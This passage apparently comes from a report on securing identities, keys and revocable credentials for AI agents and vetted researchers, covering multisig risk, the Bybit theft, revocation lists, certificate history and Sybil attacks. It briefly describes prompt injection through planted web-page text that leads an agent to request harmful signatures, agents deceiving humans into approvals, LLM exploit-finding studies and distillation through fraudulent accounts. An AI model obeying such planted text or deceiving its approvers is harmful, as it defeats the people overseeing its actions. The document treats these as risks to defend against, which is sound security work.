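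Recovery by guardians suits individuals. A user might name five people she trusts as guardians and let any three of them appoint a new key for her account. The guardians never hold her old key, but three of them who conspire, or a criminal who fools three of them, can take over the account.

A 48-hour waiting period would let Ruth cancel a false recovery with her current key, but a thief who has that key could also cancel a genuine one. A better rule would let any one guardian freeze the account immediately, while replacing the key would require three guardians and the full 48 hours. A frozen key could not cancel a recovery. One spiteful guardian could then lock Ruth out for two days, which is less harmful than losing the account. The contract should store only hashes of the guardians' addresses combined with random strings, because criminals could use a public list to find the guardians.

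Replacing a key is useful only if the identifier stays the same. An ordinary Ethereum address is computed from its public key, so a new key means a new address. A smart account's program can change which keys may sign without changing the account's address. Calder should therefore hold agent 4127's token in a smart account. Many DIDs also stay the same when a key is replaced, but some are computed directly from the key and change with it.

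An attacker who gains the power to replace keys can take over an identifier, so AgentDID keeps this power in a separate administrative key. Some other identifier systems use pre-rotation, in which Calder creates its next key pair in advance, publishes a hash of the next public key and stores the private key offline. The registry accepts a new public key only if it matches the hash and the request is signed with the corresponding private key. A thief who steals the current private key can sign as Calder until that key is replaced, but can't take over its identifier.

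### Two keys out of three

The benefit of dividing control depends on how often keys fail. Suppose Calder has three keys, and each has a 5% chance of loss and a 1% chance of theft in a year. Suppose also that the keys fail independently and that Calder replaces none of them during the year. If any two keys are enough to sign, the probability that Calder loses at least two is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.725%

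The probability that thieves get at least two is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

| Arrangement | Owner locked out | Thieves can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 1% |
| Three keys, any one is enough | 0.0125% | 2.97% |
| Three keys, any two are enough | 0.725% | 0.03% |
| Three keys, all are needed | 14.3% | 0.0001% |

Of the three-key arrangements, only two-of-three is safer than a single key against both loss and theft. If Calder always replaces a lost key within a week, a lockout happens only if a second key is lost that week, and the annual probability of a lockout falls from 0.725% to about 0.03%.

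The assumption that the keys are lost or stolen independently is doubtful. Calder might keep all three devices in one office, where a single fire would destroy them, or buy them from one manufacturer whose chips share a flaw. The next table keeps each key's total risk at 5% for loss and 1% for theft, but assigns part of that risk to events that affect all three keys at once.

| Share of each key's risk that comes from common events | Owner locked out | Thieves can sign |
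|---|---|---|
| None | 0.725% | 0.03% |
| One tenth | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Half | 2.7% | 0.51% |
| All | 5% | 1% |

Even when events that affect all the keys at once cause only a tenth of the risk, theft becomes about four times as likely. When they cause all of it, three keys are no safer than one. Adding a fourth key to the same safe would help Calder less than keeping its keys in different buildings, on different makes of device and with people who report to different managers.

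### The Bybit theft

Several signers can also fail together without anyone stealing a key. On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion of ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. Bybit required several employees to approve each transfer from its offline wallet, which they did through another company's software, Safe{Wallet}.

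The attackers had tricked a Safe developer and taken control of the developer's computer. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they stole session codes that got them past Safe's multi-factor login, then altered the web page that customers used to approve transfers. Fortune (2025) reports that the added code was designed only for Bybit. When Bybit's employees opened what looked like a routine transfer, they saw the expected destination but signed a different transaction.

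SecurityWeek reported that the investigators Bybit hired found no sign of a breach in Bybit's systems, and that Safe said its smart contracts were unaffected. The signatures were valid, so the blockchain carried out the instruction. Communications of the ACM notes that Bybit's customers had no equivalent of US bank deposit insurance. Within a month, the hackers had converted 86% of the stolen ether to bitcoin.

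Calder's managers could make the same mistake. Their screens might show "add researcher Ruth" while their devices signed "replace Calder's controlling key". After the theft, Safe told users to verify every transaction on the signing device, according to TechTarget. That works only if the device displays the instruction in words a person can understand. The Wilson Center also recommends simulating a transaction before signing it, checking it through a separate system and delaying large withdrawals. A registry could similarly wait a day before a change of controlling key takes effect, and send a notice through a channel that the signing software doesn't control.

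### Keys that agents use

Calder can keep its controlling key in a safe and bring it out twice a year, but an agent may need to sign hundreds of times an hour. An attacker can also plant text in a web page that causes the agent to request a harmful signature. This gives the attacker what a stolen key would provide, even though the key never leaves its hardware.

The language model should therefore only propose actions, as in ChainIT's payment system, while a separate program with fixed rules holds the key and signs. Marino and Juels want researchers to develop safeguards including spending limits, a required second signature from a trusted agent, and evidence of human approval for unusual transactions. They warn that an agent might deceive a person into approving something harmful. A second agent may fail along with the first if both run the same model and read the same malicious page.

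Running many copies of an agent also raises the risk of a leaked key. If Calder runs fifty copies with one shared key, and each copy has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Giving each copy its own key doesn't change the chance that at least one leaks, but a thief who gets one key has only that copy's permissions, and Calder can retire that key while the other 49 copies keep working.

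A session key works only for a short period or a single job. If it expires after an hour, a thief who copies it at a random moment has 30 minutes on average to use it. Expiry offers little protection if the thief still controls the machine, because the next session key will arrive there too. Long jobs also run past the expiry of their tokens, so the agent needs a way to renew the tokens. South recommends making renewal consistent with the narrowest permission the job needs. The credential that authorises renewal lasts longer than the session and needs stronger protection.

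Sealing an agent's key in secure hardware prevents copying, but the key is lost if the chip breaks. It is therefore better to put a replaceable session key in the chip and keep the agent's controlling key elsewhere.

Xiong and colleagues found that on Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents in the ERC-8004 registry. A thief with the key to one of those wallets could seize many identities at once. Calder can limit the damage by dividing its agents among several smart accounts, though it would then have more keys to manage.

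*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends tying an agent's identity to its permitted tasks. This also limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. If a service checks which tasks are permitted, a thief with a booking agent's key can make unwanted bookings but can't use the key to scan a bank's servers.

### Flaws in the registry and its upgrade keys

Even if Calder protected every key, it could still lose control of its entry through a flaw in the registry's smart contract. AI models have become good at finding such flaws. In a December 2025 study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In simulation, the models together produced working attacks on 207 of them.

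Because models may have read about some of those attacks in training, the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20. Two models then examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and each found two new flaws. An average GPT-5 run cost $1.22. A real attacker exploited one of the flaws four days after the models found it.

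The study measured stolen money, which a registry contract may not hold, but both new flaws would still be serious in a registry. One contract let anyone change its records through a function that should only have read them, and the other failed to check who was entitled to a payment. Similar mistakes in a registry could let a stranger rewrite Calder's entry or claim one of its agents.

Later tests gave conflicting results before stronger models arrived. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on exploiting known flaws, up from 33% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts, objected that at least four of the benchmark's "high severity" flaws were not exploitable in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 real incidents from after the models' release.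 The best agent found 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts produced a complete, profitable attack.

Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 recent contracts in an updated version of Anthropic's test, taking $35 million in simulation. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Peng and colleagues made agents gather more of the information themselves and Anthropic allowed eight attempts at each contract. Still, designers should no longer rely on the earlier failures, especially since Anthropic has released newer Mythos models.

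Defenders can use the same models. At $1.22 a run, scanning one contract daily would cost about $445 a year. A clean scan doesn't prove that the contract is safe, because agents can miss flaws. OpenAI found that they sometimes stop searching after finding one. A system can also be unsafe even if its contract is flawless. Crypto Valley Journal's *OpenZeppelin co-founder calls all of DeFi unsafe* describes a $292 million loss caused by the configuration around the audited code, which had no flaw.

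Operators often make a contract repairable with a proxy, a small contract at a fixed address that passes requests to a second contract. An administrator can fix flaws by pointing the proxy to new code, without changing the address. But anyone who steals the administrator's key can replace the registry's rules. The ERC-8004 Identity Registry on the Mantle blockchain is an upgradeable proxy, according to Mantlescan, which displays contract code on that blockchain.

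*ERC-8004 in production* (2026), a forum post by a developer who signs as Tiago, objects that one shared registry per blockchain makes every agent depend on one administrator's key. Tiago's project instead gives each collection of agents its own registry with its own owner. A breach then affects fewer agents, but a service has to find and check many registries, some of which may have careless owners.

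It can be hard to find out who can upgrade a contract. Tesseract Academy (2026), a little-known publisher, examined 656 upgradeable contracts and found that in 556 of them, another account or contract controlled the account listed as administrator. An evaluator should ask the operator to name the people at the end of that chain and say how many of them must agree to an upgrade.

A sensible registry would require at least three of five independent organisations to approve an upgrade, then wait a week before applying it. Providers could use the week to inspect the new code or switch to a saved copy of the record. In an emergency, a smaller group could pause new registrations and key changes, but not alter existing entries. It should still be possible to withdraw credentials during a pause, since otherwise an attacker could trigger one to keep a stolen credential valid.

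### Signs of a compromised key and the order of response

The clearest sign of theft is a valid signature that the owner's own records don't contain. Calder should therefore log everything its keys sign and compare that log with the providers' records. Other warning signs include:

- a change to a key, guardian or agent's wallet that nobody at Calder requested;
- use of a key from two distant places at once;
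- an agent's requests for servers or payments unrelated to its job;
- any use of a key that Calder has retired.

Some of these have innocent explanations, such as a new office network. A brief freeze costs little compared with a theft, so Calder should freeze first and investigate afterwards:

1. Ask the providers to block the key and close its open sessions. Blocking only new logins would leave the thief connected.
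2. Freeze the account, and use a separate controlling key to stop further changes to the registry entry. Do this from a clean device, because the thief may still control the usual one.
3. Cancel the affected credentials and delegations, and move any money the key can reach.
4. Save the logs and find out how the thief got in. A new key on an infected computer would soon be in the same hands.
5. Create and register the new key, then restore access in stages, beginning with the least dangerous permissions.
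6. Review everything the old key signed since the last time it was certainly safe, and warn everyone who relied on it.

The final review is hardest when the stolen key is the one Calder uses to sign credentials. If the theft happened on March 5, the thief can write a false credential dated February 20, and its signature will be valid. Calder can prepare by adding a randomised hash of each credential to a public log when it issues the credential. Providers can then keep accepting credentials that were in the log before March 5 and reject the rest, so Calder doesn't have to replace all 200 researchers' credentials in one day. A blockchain could also record when each hash was added.

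## Withdrawing access that has been granted

Calder can cancel a stolen credential in seconds, but the credential will keep working until the AI provider's software detects the change. A fast agent can do a lot in that time. A registry's rules must also specify who may revoke a credential, because anyone with that power can lock out honest users.

### Reasons to revoke and routes of appeal

| Reason | Who should act | What the holder might dispute |
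|---|---|---|
| A stolen key | Ruth, Calder or the provider | Very little, if she soon gets a new key |
| Misuse of a model | The provider blocks the account, and Calder decides about the credential | Whether she did it, or had permission |
| A lost job | Calder | Whether she has really left |
| A government sanction | The provider, on the government's order | Whether the order applies to her |
| A changed model in an agent | The service or issuer that tested the old model | Whether the change matters |
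| An unreliable issuer | Each provider, or the body that keeps a shared list of issuers | Whether her own vetting was sound |

If a provider sees Ruth attacking a hospital, it can immediately block her account on its own servers. It shouldn't also be able to cancel the credential Calder issued her, since that would shut her out of every service that relies on it. Calder can decide whether to cancel it after seeing the evidence.

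Calder may be slow to act against a valuable employee. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), the W3C's standard for publishing the status of credentials, allows one party to issue a credential and another to withdraw it. An industry body could therefore cancel a credential that Calder wanted to keep valid.

The standard also distinguishes suspension, which is reversible, from revocation, which is permanent. Suspension is the better response to an unproven accusation. In the earlier example of a fingerprint test for substituted models, only about one flag in twelve was correct, so revoking every flagged agent's credential would exclude about eleven honest agents for each dishonest one.

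Suppose a provider reports that someone used Ruth's key in an attack, and Calder suspends her credential that day. Calder should tell her when the attack happened, which key the attacker used and which rule she allegedly broke. She could have a week to answer, and a reviewer who wasn't involved in the suspension could decide within 14 days. If a thief had copied her key, Calder would issue a credential for a new one. Until then she might keep her access to general models but not to those that write attack code.

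Ruth also needs a way to appeal against Calder itself, which might cancel her credential out of spite during a pay dispute. The body that approves employers could hear this appeal, because it can threaten to remove Calder from its list. If she lost access because of a sanction, she would have to go to the government agency or a court, since the provider can't lawfully ignore the sanction. A smart contract could lift a suspension if nobody confirmed it within 14 days, but a person would still have to weigh the evidence.

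The reasons for a revocation should stay private. The W3C format can carry messages as well as a yes or no, and Longley and colleagues warn that an issuer could later add one such as "canceled due to illegal activity". That accusation would remain on a blockchain even after a successful appeal.

### Four methods of revocation

The most direct method is for the provider to look up the credential in a registry before it answers each request. Calder puts a random serial number in Ruth's credential and revokes the credential by writing "revoked" beside that number in the registry. If the registry is a smart contract, it accepts changes to the entry only if they are signed with Calder's key. A provider that keeps its own copy of the blockchain can look up entries privately, but one that queries another company's server shows that company which credentials are in use.

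Storing a separate entry for each credential may soon cost more on Ethereum. The network's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, sharply raises the price of creating new stored records, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). As of late November, the developers had not set a date for the upgrade on the main network. A contract can reduce the cost by packing 256 yes-or-no statuses into one storage slot, so the statuses of 200,000 holders would fit in 782 slots.

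The W3C's Bitstring Status List uses the same kind of packing in a file on an ordinary web server:

1. When Calder issues the credential, its software picks a random position in the list for Ruth, say 94,312. It writes that position and the list's web address into the credential.
2. Calder signs and publishes the list, which has one bit for each position: 0 for valid and 1 for revoked.
3. The provider downloads the list, checks the signature and reads bit 94,312.
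4. The provider keeps the list for a set time, perhaps five minutes, and then downloads a new one.

A list for 200,000 holders takes 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. If Calder has revoked only a few credentials, compression reduces the list to a few hundred bytes. Ruth's wallet can also supply a recent signed copy, which helps if the provider can't reach the server. The provider has to check the copy's date, because a user whose credential has been revoked could send a list from before the revocation.

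The provider downloads the whole list, so the publisher can't tell whose status it is checking. This protects privacy best when the list covers many people. Calder has only 200 researchers, so most positions on its own list would be empty, and forty employers would protect their staff better by sharing a list. A dishonest issuer could still track Ruth by putting her on a list by herself.

Her position in the list also creates a privacy problem. It is the same at every visit, so services can link her visits even if a zero-knowledge proof hides her name. A provider that has seen her position can also keep checking the bit there and find out when she leaves her job. Longley and colleagues suggest replacing credentials regularly, for example every three months, with a new position each time.

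A cryptographic accumulator avoids the fixed position by combining all valid credentials into one number. Suppose three holders have the primes 3, 5 and 7, and Ruth's is 3. The publisher computes A = 2^(3 × 5 × 7) = 2¹⁰⁵. Ruth receives a number called a witness, 2³⁵, which proves that she belongs to the set because (2³⁵)³ = 2¹⁰⁵.

If the publisher then revokes the holder whose prime is 5, A becomes 2²¹. Ruth's old witness still gives 2¹⁰⁵, which no longer matches A, so she needs a new one, 2⁷. Real systems use much larger primes and keep only the remainder after dividing by a huge number whose factors are secret. This stops a revoked holder from working out a new witness.

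Ruth's wallet sends a zero-knowledge proof that she has a signed credential and a witness that matches the current A. The proof reveals neither, so providers can't use her revocation status to link her visits.

The fourth method is to let credentials expire quickly. Each hour, Calder's server checks that Ruth still works there and signs a new credential that lasts an hour. To withdraw her access, the server stops signing new ones. An issuer with 200,000 holders would have to sign about 56 credentials a second. The issuer's server and signing key would also have to stay online, so Ruth could no longer rely on her credential while Calder's computers were off.

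| Method | Delay after the issuer acts | Data | Privacy | If the status source is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | Until the change appears in the registry | One lookup per request | The server's operator sees each lookup, unless the provider has its own copy | The provider must refuse everyone or take a risk |
| Bitstring Status List | Up to the refresh interval | 25 kilobytes for 200,000 holders, before compression | The issuer doesn't see visits, but services can link them | The provider can use its saved list for a while |
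| Accumulator with zero-knowledge proof | Up to the age of the value the provider accepts | A few hundred bytes, plus updates for holders | Neither the issuer nor the services can link visits | Saved values still work, but holders may miss updates |
| Short-lived credential | Up to the credential's remaining life | No list, but constant renewals | The issuer sees renewals, not visits | Existing credentials work until they expire, then everyone loses access |

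### The cost of a small shared record

An accumulator is a shared record that stays small however many holders there are. Christ and Bonneau (2024), in *Limits on Revocable Proof Systems, With Implications for Stateless Blockchains*, proved that whenever the shared record is small, many holders must keep updating their proofs.

Let n be the number of holders, |V| the size of the shared record in bits, and k the number of remaining holders whose proofs may have to change after a round of revocations. Let X be the number of different groups that the issuer could revoke without exceeding k. Apart from rounding, the theorem is:

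|V| ≥ log₂ X − k log₂ n

The proof treats revocation as a way to send a message. Someone who has every holder's old proof can test each one against the new shared record. Those that fail belong either to revoked holders or to holders who need an update. Listing the holders who need an update takes at most k log₂ n bits. The record and that list together identify exactly whose credentials the issuer revoked, so they must contain enough bits to distinguish all X possible groups of revoked holders.

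If 10,000 of 200,000 holders lose their access, specifying which 10,000 takes about 57,000 bits, or 7.2 kilobytes. A 2,048-bit accumulator value is far too small to hold that information, and each updated proof can make up for only about 17.6 bits of the difference. Even with the best possible design, more than 3,100 of the remaining 190,000 holders would therefore need new proofs for at least half of the possible groups of 10,000. The simple accumulator above would require new proofs for all 190,000.

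Christ and Bonneau also show that as a system grows, either the shared record must grow in proportion to the number of holders, or nearly that many proofs must change. A bitstring uses the large record, so Ruth's position never has to change. Short-lived credentials need no shared record, but every holder has to renew.

The theorem is a serious problem for a blockchain meant to let millions of users stay offline for months. It matters much less for an access registry, because a server can easily store 25 kilobytes. Even a list for a billion agents would take only 125 megabytes before compression.

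If Ruth needs visits that nobody can link, she can have someone else keep her witness current. Christ and Bonneau, in *On the impossibility of stateless blockchains*, describe "proof-serving nodes", which store the full record and compute fresh proofs for users. Ruth would have to trust the node not to record when she asked for a proof. Better algorithms can also reduce the work of updating proofs. *Vector Commitments with Efficient Updates* (2023) reports that ordinary hardware can update one kind of proof in under about a second, though designs that send out less update data tend to require more computation.

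### How many calls get through

Suppose an agent makes ten calls a second and the provider downloads a new status list every five minutes. If Calder revokes the agent's credential just after a download, the agent can make 3,000 more calls. On average it would make 1,500.

| Source of delay | Longest or typical delay | Calls at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| Finality on Solana | About 0.15 seconds | 1 or 2 |
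| Fast confirmation on Ethereum | About 13 seconds | 130 |
| Five-minute status list | Up to 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| Finality on Ethereum | 13 to 19 minutes | 7,800 to 11,400 |
| One-hour credential | Up to 1 hour | 36,000 |

Finality is the point after which a blockchain's participants can't normally reverse an entry. Solana, another public blockchain, switched to a new method of agreement on October 21, 2026. Its developer Anza says this cut the time to finality from 12.8 seconds to about 150 milliseconds, according to The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026). Crypto Valley Journal's *Solana Alpenglow upgrade to cut finality to 150 milliseconds* notes that Solana calls the 150-millisecond figure an expectation rather than a constant.

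The Ethereum times come from the Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule*. The 13-second signal is reliable only if messages cross the network in less than eight seconds and honest operators control at least 75% of the money operators have deposited as security. Finality takes longer but doesn't depend on fast messages.

These delays can add up. A provider that waited for finality on Ethereum and then refreshed its saved copy every five minutes could take 24 minutes to stop the agent, enough time for the agent to make 14,400 calls.

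The provider can block the agent as soon as it sees Calder's valid signature on a revocation, and check later whether the entry became final. If the blockchain drops the entry, an honest agent may lose a few minutes of work. Restoring access is more dangerous, because a mistake could let an attacker in, so the provider should wait for finality first.

Calder can also send the signed revocation straight to the providers. This avoids the wait for a block and the risk that the computers assembling blocks leave the entry out. Ethereum developers have planned a change that would make such omissions harder, but The Block reports that in November they debated dropping it to focus on protection against quantum computers.

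The refresh interval is the easiest delay to reduce. Downloading a 25-kilobyte list every five seconds would reduce the agent's 3,000 calls to 50. It would use about 432 megabytes a day, which is trivial for an AI company. Moving the list to a faster blockchain would help much less if the provider still refreshed its copy every five minutes.

### Evidence from web certificates

Web browsers have dealt with revocation on a far larger scale. If someone steals a website's private key, the certificate authority must revoke the site's certificate, and browsers need to detect the revocation. For years, many browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check a certificate's status with the authority while connecting to the site.

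These checks were slow and unreliable. *OCSP performance*, a browser developer's account, reports that in 2015 about 15% of them timed out and successful ones took about 350 milliseconds. When a check fails, a browser can "hard fail" by treating the certificate as invalid, or "soft fail" by treating it as valid (Mozilla, *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*). Browsers generally chose to soft fail, since hard failing would have broken a large share of connections. But Insufficient Coffee (2020), a blog by a Mozilla developer, points out that soft failing is unsafe when an attacker controls the connection, because the attacker can block the check.

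OCSP also let certificate authorities see which websites people were visiting. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, gave this as its main reason for closing its OCSP service (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month.

The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, has meanwhile moved towards shorter lifetimes:

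| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Forum votes to make OCSP optional, require downloadable revocation lists and exempt certificates that last ten days or less from revocation |
| April 2025 | The Forum votes to cut the maximum lifetime of other certificates in stages |
| August 2025 | Let's Encrypt closes its OCSP service |
| January 2026 | Let's Encrypt makes certificates that last 160 hours generally available |
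| March 2026 | The maximum lifetime falls from 398 days to 200, and the limit for exempt certificates falls to seven days |
| March 2027 | The maximum is due to fall to 100 days |
| March 2029 | The maximum is due to fall to 47 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) created the exemption for short-lived certificates. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which set the later limits, argues that browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably, whereas revocation requires several parties to act. Certificate authorities don't always revoke certificates on time, even when they know which ones are affected. No member voted against the 2025 ballot, though five authorities abstained.

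Short lifetimes require automatic renewal. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that Let's Encrypt keeps its shortest certificates optional because some customers haven't automated renewal. Most of its certificates still last 90 days, but Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* sets a 45-day maximum by February 2028.

Downloaded lists have also improved. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how Firefox now downloads a compact record of every revoked certificate. The record is updated every 12 hours and requires downloading about 300 kilobytes a day. As Firefox adopted it, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Chrome's daily list was twice as large and covered only about 1% of revocations.

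Experience with web certificates is strong evidence against checking every request with the issuer. It is weaker evidence for relying on expiry alone, because Firefox's list of revoked certificates works well and even the shortest-lived web certificates last too long for AI agents. Those certificates last 160 hours, in which an agent making ten calls a second could make 5.76 million calls. An AI provider can combine expiry with a list by accepting only credentials that last an hour and downloading a status list every few seconds.

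AI providers can also hard fail more often than browsers, because they have fewer users and can maintain backup connections. A provider might accept an hour-old revocation list for ordinary questions but refuse to run attack tools if its list is more than a minute old. Blackburn and colleagues apply a similar rule to payments, accepting a saved status for low-risk transactions and requiring a live check for risky ones.

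### Stopping an agent and its helper

Suppose Calder dismisses Ruth at 10:50, while her agent's helper is scanning the bank's archive server. The agent and the helper have their own keys, so both can still produce valid signatures.

The helper sends the bank's gateway all four grants in the chain. If Calder cancels its grant to Ruth and the gateway checks every grant, the helper's next request will fail. Calder doesn't need to know that the helper exists. But the helper could keep working for several reasons:

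- Calder cancels Ruth's vetting credential but forgets its separate grant to her. The grant should require a valid vetting credential, and the gateway should check both.
- The gateway checks only the helper's own grant, which nobody has cancelled.
- An outside service checks the chain once and gives the helper a login code that lasts eight hours.
- Three services pass the news along, each asking the previous one every five minutes. The delays add up to 15 minutes, or 9,000 calls at ten a second.
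- The helper started a long scan before the revocation, and the gateway doesn't check again until the scan ends.

A manager may hesitate to cancel a shared API key, because that stops every agent using it. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys. They also found no deployed standard for verifying chains of several delegations, so a designer can't assume that an outside service will check Ruth's status when the helper calls.

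Short-lived grants can end access even at services that don't check status lists. Suppose Ruth's agent must renew its grant every five minutes by showing that her credential is still valid, and the helper must renew its grant from the agent. If no grant can outlast the one it came from, the helper loses its authority within five minutes of Ruth's dismissal, however long the chain is. Each service only has to enforce the expiry time, including on connections that are already open.

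Revocation should also leave unrelated permissions in place. A helper that another client has hired separately can continue that client's work. But it may still have the bank's data in its memory, so the operator should keep each client's files apart.

### Access that nobody can take back

Revocation prevents new requests, but someone who has already used the system keeps whatever they obtained before the gateway closed the connection. Recovering it is a separate task and often impossible.

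The provider can cancel Ruth's queued jobs, delete files on its own servers and disable any API keys her agent created. If the agent has ordered a payment that hasn't gone through, the bank may be able to stop it. But if a model has given Ruth working attack code, she can keep a copy on a memory stick. A contract may require her to delete it, but Calder can't easily confirm that she has, so repairing the flaw that the code exploits is more useful. A readable copy of a model's weights is worse than a copy of the code, because whoever has it can use the model for any number of future requests.

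Limits on use are therefore worth setting before anything goes wrong. If the provider allows Ruth 200 requests a day, an agent using her credential at ten calls a second will reach the limit in 20 seconds, so a five-minute delay can expose at most 200 answers. The provider can then check its logs for which of those answers described unrepaired flaws and warn the software's makers.

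## Preventing one party from enrolling many times

A limit of 200 requests per account per day protects a provider only if each user has one account. Someone with fifty accounts can make 10,000 requests a day, and banning one account removes only 2% of that capacity. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party creates multiple identities to pose as many users.

Quotas, bans and votes all fail when one party can enrol many times. The party's total quota grows with each account it opens, and a banned person can return under another name. If twenty AI providers vote on which employers to trust, an outsider who enrols as 21 extra members has a majority.

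Public blockchains avoid this problem by basing influence over the ledger on resources instead of the number of participants. Influence is proportional to computing power in Bitcoin and to deposited money in Ethereum, so a party gains nothing by splitting into a thousand identities. An AI provider could ration access the same way, but the richest customers would get the most access, whether or not they were safe.

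### Douceur's result

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studies computers that know one another only through messages. An honest computer presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present several. The paper assumes that every message arrives and that nobody can break the cryptography. Even under these conditions, which favour the defenders, a dishonest computer can pass off several identities as separate computers.

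In Douceur's model, a computer can learn about a stranger from a trusted agency, from its own tests or from other participants. Douceur examined what it can learn from the last two sources alone.

A test has to demand something that one computer could not do for two identities, such as solving a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine a full minute. He proved two limits on such tests:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities. If the weakest participant has one laptop, someone who rents 1,000 similar machines can pass as 1,000 people.
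- Unless all the tests happen at the same time, one machine can pass them one after another and present any number of identities.

Relying on other participants has similar problems. Suppose a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for it:

- A group of q attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of invented members. A smaller group can do the same if it has enough computing power to pass as q members.
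- If the honest members don't coordinate the times of their tests, even the weakest attacker can present about C/q identities, where C is the number of honest members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers, that is 100 identities.

Without a central authority, a system can therefore rule out the attack only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same moment, and each new identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in any large system, and they are unrealistic for AI services, whose customers range from students with laptops to companies with data centres.

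The theorem shows that an attack is possible, not that it is worth the money. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the theorem also doesn't explain how an authority could ensure that each person enrols only once. Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisations that hand out addresses.

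The theorem still applies if the registry is on a blockchain. A smart contract can reject a passport number it has already recorded, but it can't detect that two new keys belong to the same person.

### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies do it openly to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can also use it to copy abilities it didn't pay to develop. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

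Anthropic's figures are consistent with each other. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, which makes 16.55 million, or about 690 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges on each. Anthropic also described a single proxy network, a service that resells access, with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. These should not be added to the 24,000, because they also carried other customers' requests. Outsiders can check this arithmetic but not the attributions, which depend on Anthropic's logs.

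Later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. If each account had been limited to 200 a day, Alibaba would have needed about 15,000 accounts to do the same. But that limit wouldn't have restricted Moonshot, which sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers in one ten-day period. It spread them across 5,380 accounts, so each sent fewer than six a day on average.

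Bans had little effect on their own. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. The banned accounts had used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which cost very little to replace. Requiring a real person behind each account would make replacement harder, but it wouldn't stop proxy services from using API keys stolen from legitimate customers. SenseTime, another Chinese company, got part of its data without accounts by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

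A provider can also make each account less useful to someone trying to copy its model. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* credits safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning and make it harder to probe the model repeatedly through proxy networks. This is a larger reduction than most identity checks could be expected to achieve, and it didn't require honest customers to prove anything.

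### When an extra identity pays

An extra identity is worth buying when it yields more than it costs. Let q be the number of requests an account can make each day, d the number of days before the provider bans it, v the gain from each answer after paying the provider's fee, and c the price of the identity. Then:

profit per identity = q × d × v − c

Suppose a company that copies models rents verified identities from real people for $30 each. Each identity unlocks an account with 200 requests a day, each answer is worth five cents more to the company than the provider charges, and the provider takes ten days to notice. The company earns $100 from each account, or $70 after rent, so it makes $70,000 from 1,000 identities.

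| Change by the provider | Income per identity | Cost per identity | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $30 | $70 |
| Ban after three days instead of ten | $30 | $30 | $0 |
| Limit of 50 requests a day | $25 | $30 | −$5 |
| $100 deposit, lost after a ban | $100 | $130 | −$30 |
| Stricter checks that raise the rent to $120 | $100 | $120 | −$20 |

At these prices, faster detection helps as much as making identities much more expensive. The lower limit would also hamper Ruth, who may need all 200 requests, while a deposit would cost her little unless the provider banned her by mistake.

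Proof of personhood, meaning evidence that an account belongs to a real human who has not enrolled before, raises the cost of an account, c, from a few cents for an email address to whatever a stranger will accept for the use of their identity. This discourages people who need thousands of accounts, but not a criminal who would pay $3,000 for an identity to get a single answer, such as working code for attacking a bank that is worth $1 million to him. The defences against him are vetting and the model's safeguards.

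### Documents, bodies, friends and money

| Evidence | What makes duplicates difficult | Who may be left out | How an attacker can still get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | The state gives each person one number | People without papers, or from countries the checker doesn't cover | Rent or steal documents, or have help from a government |
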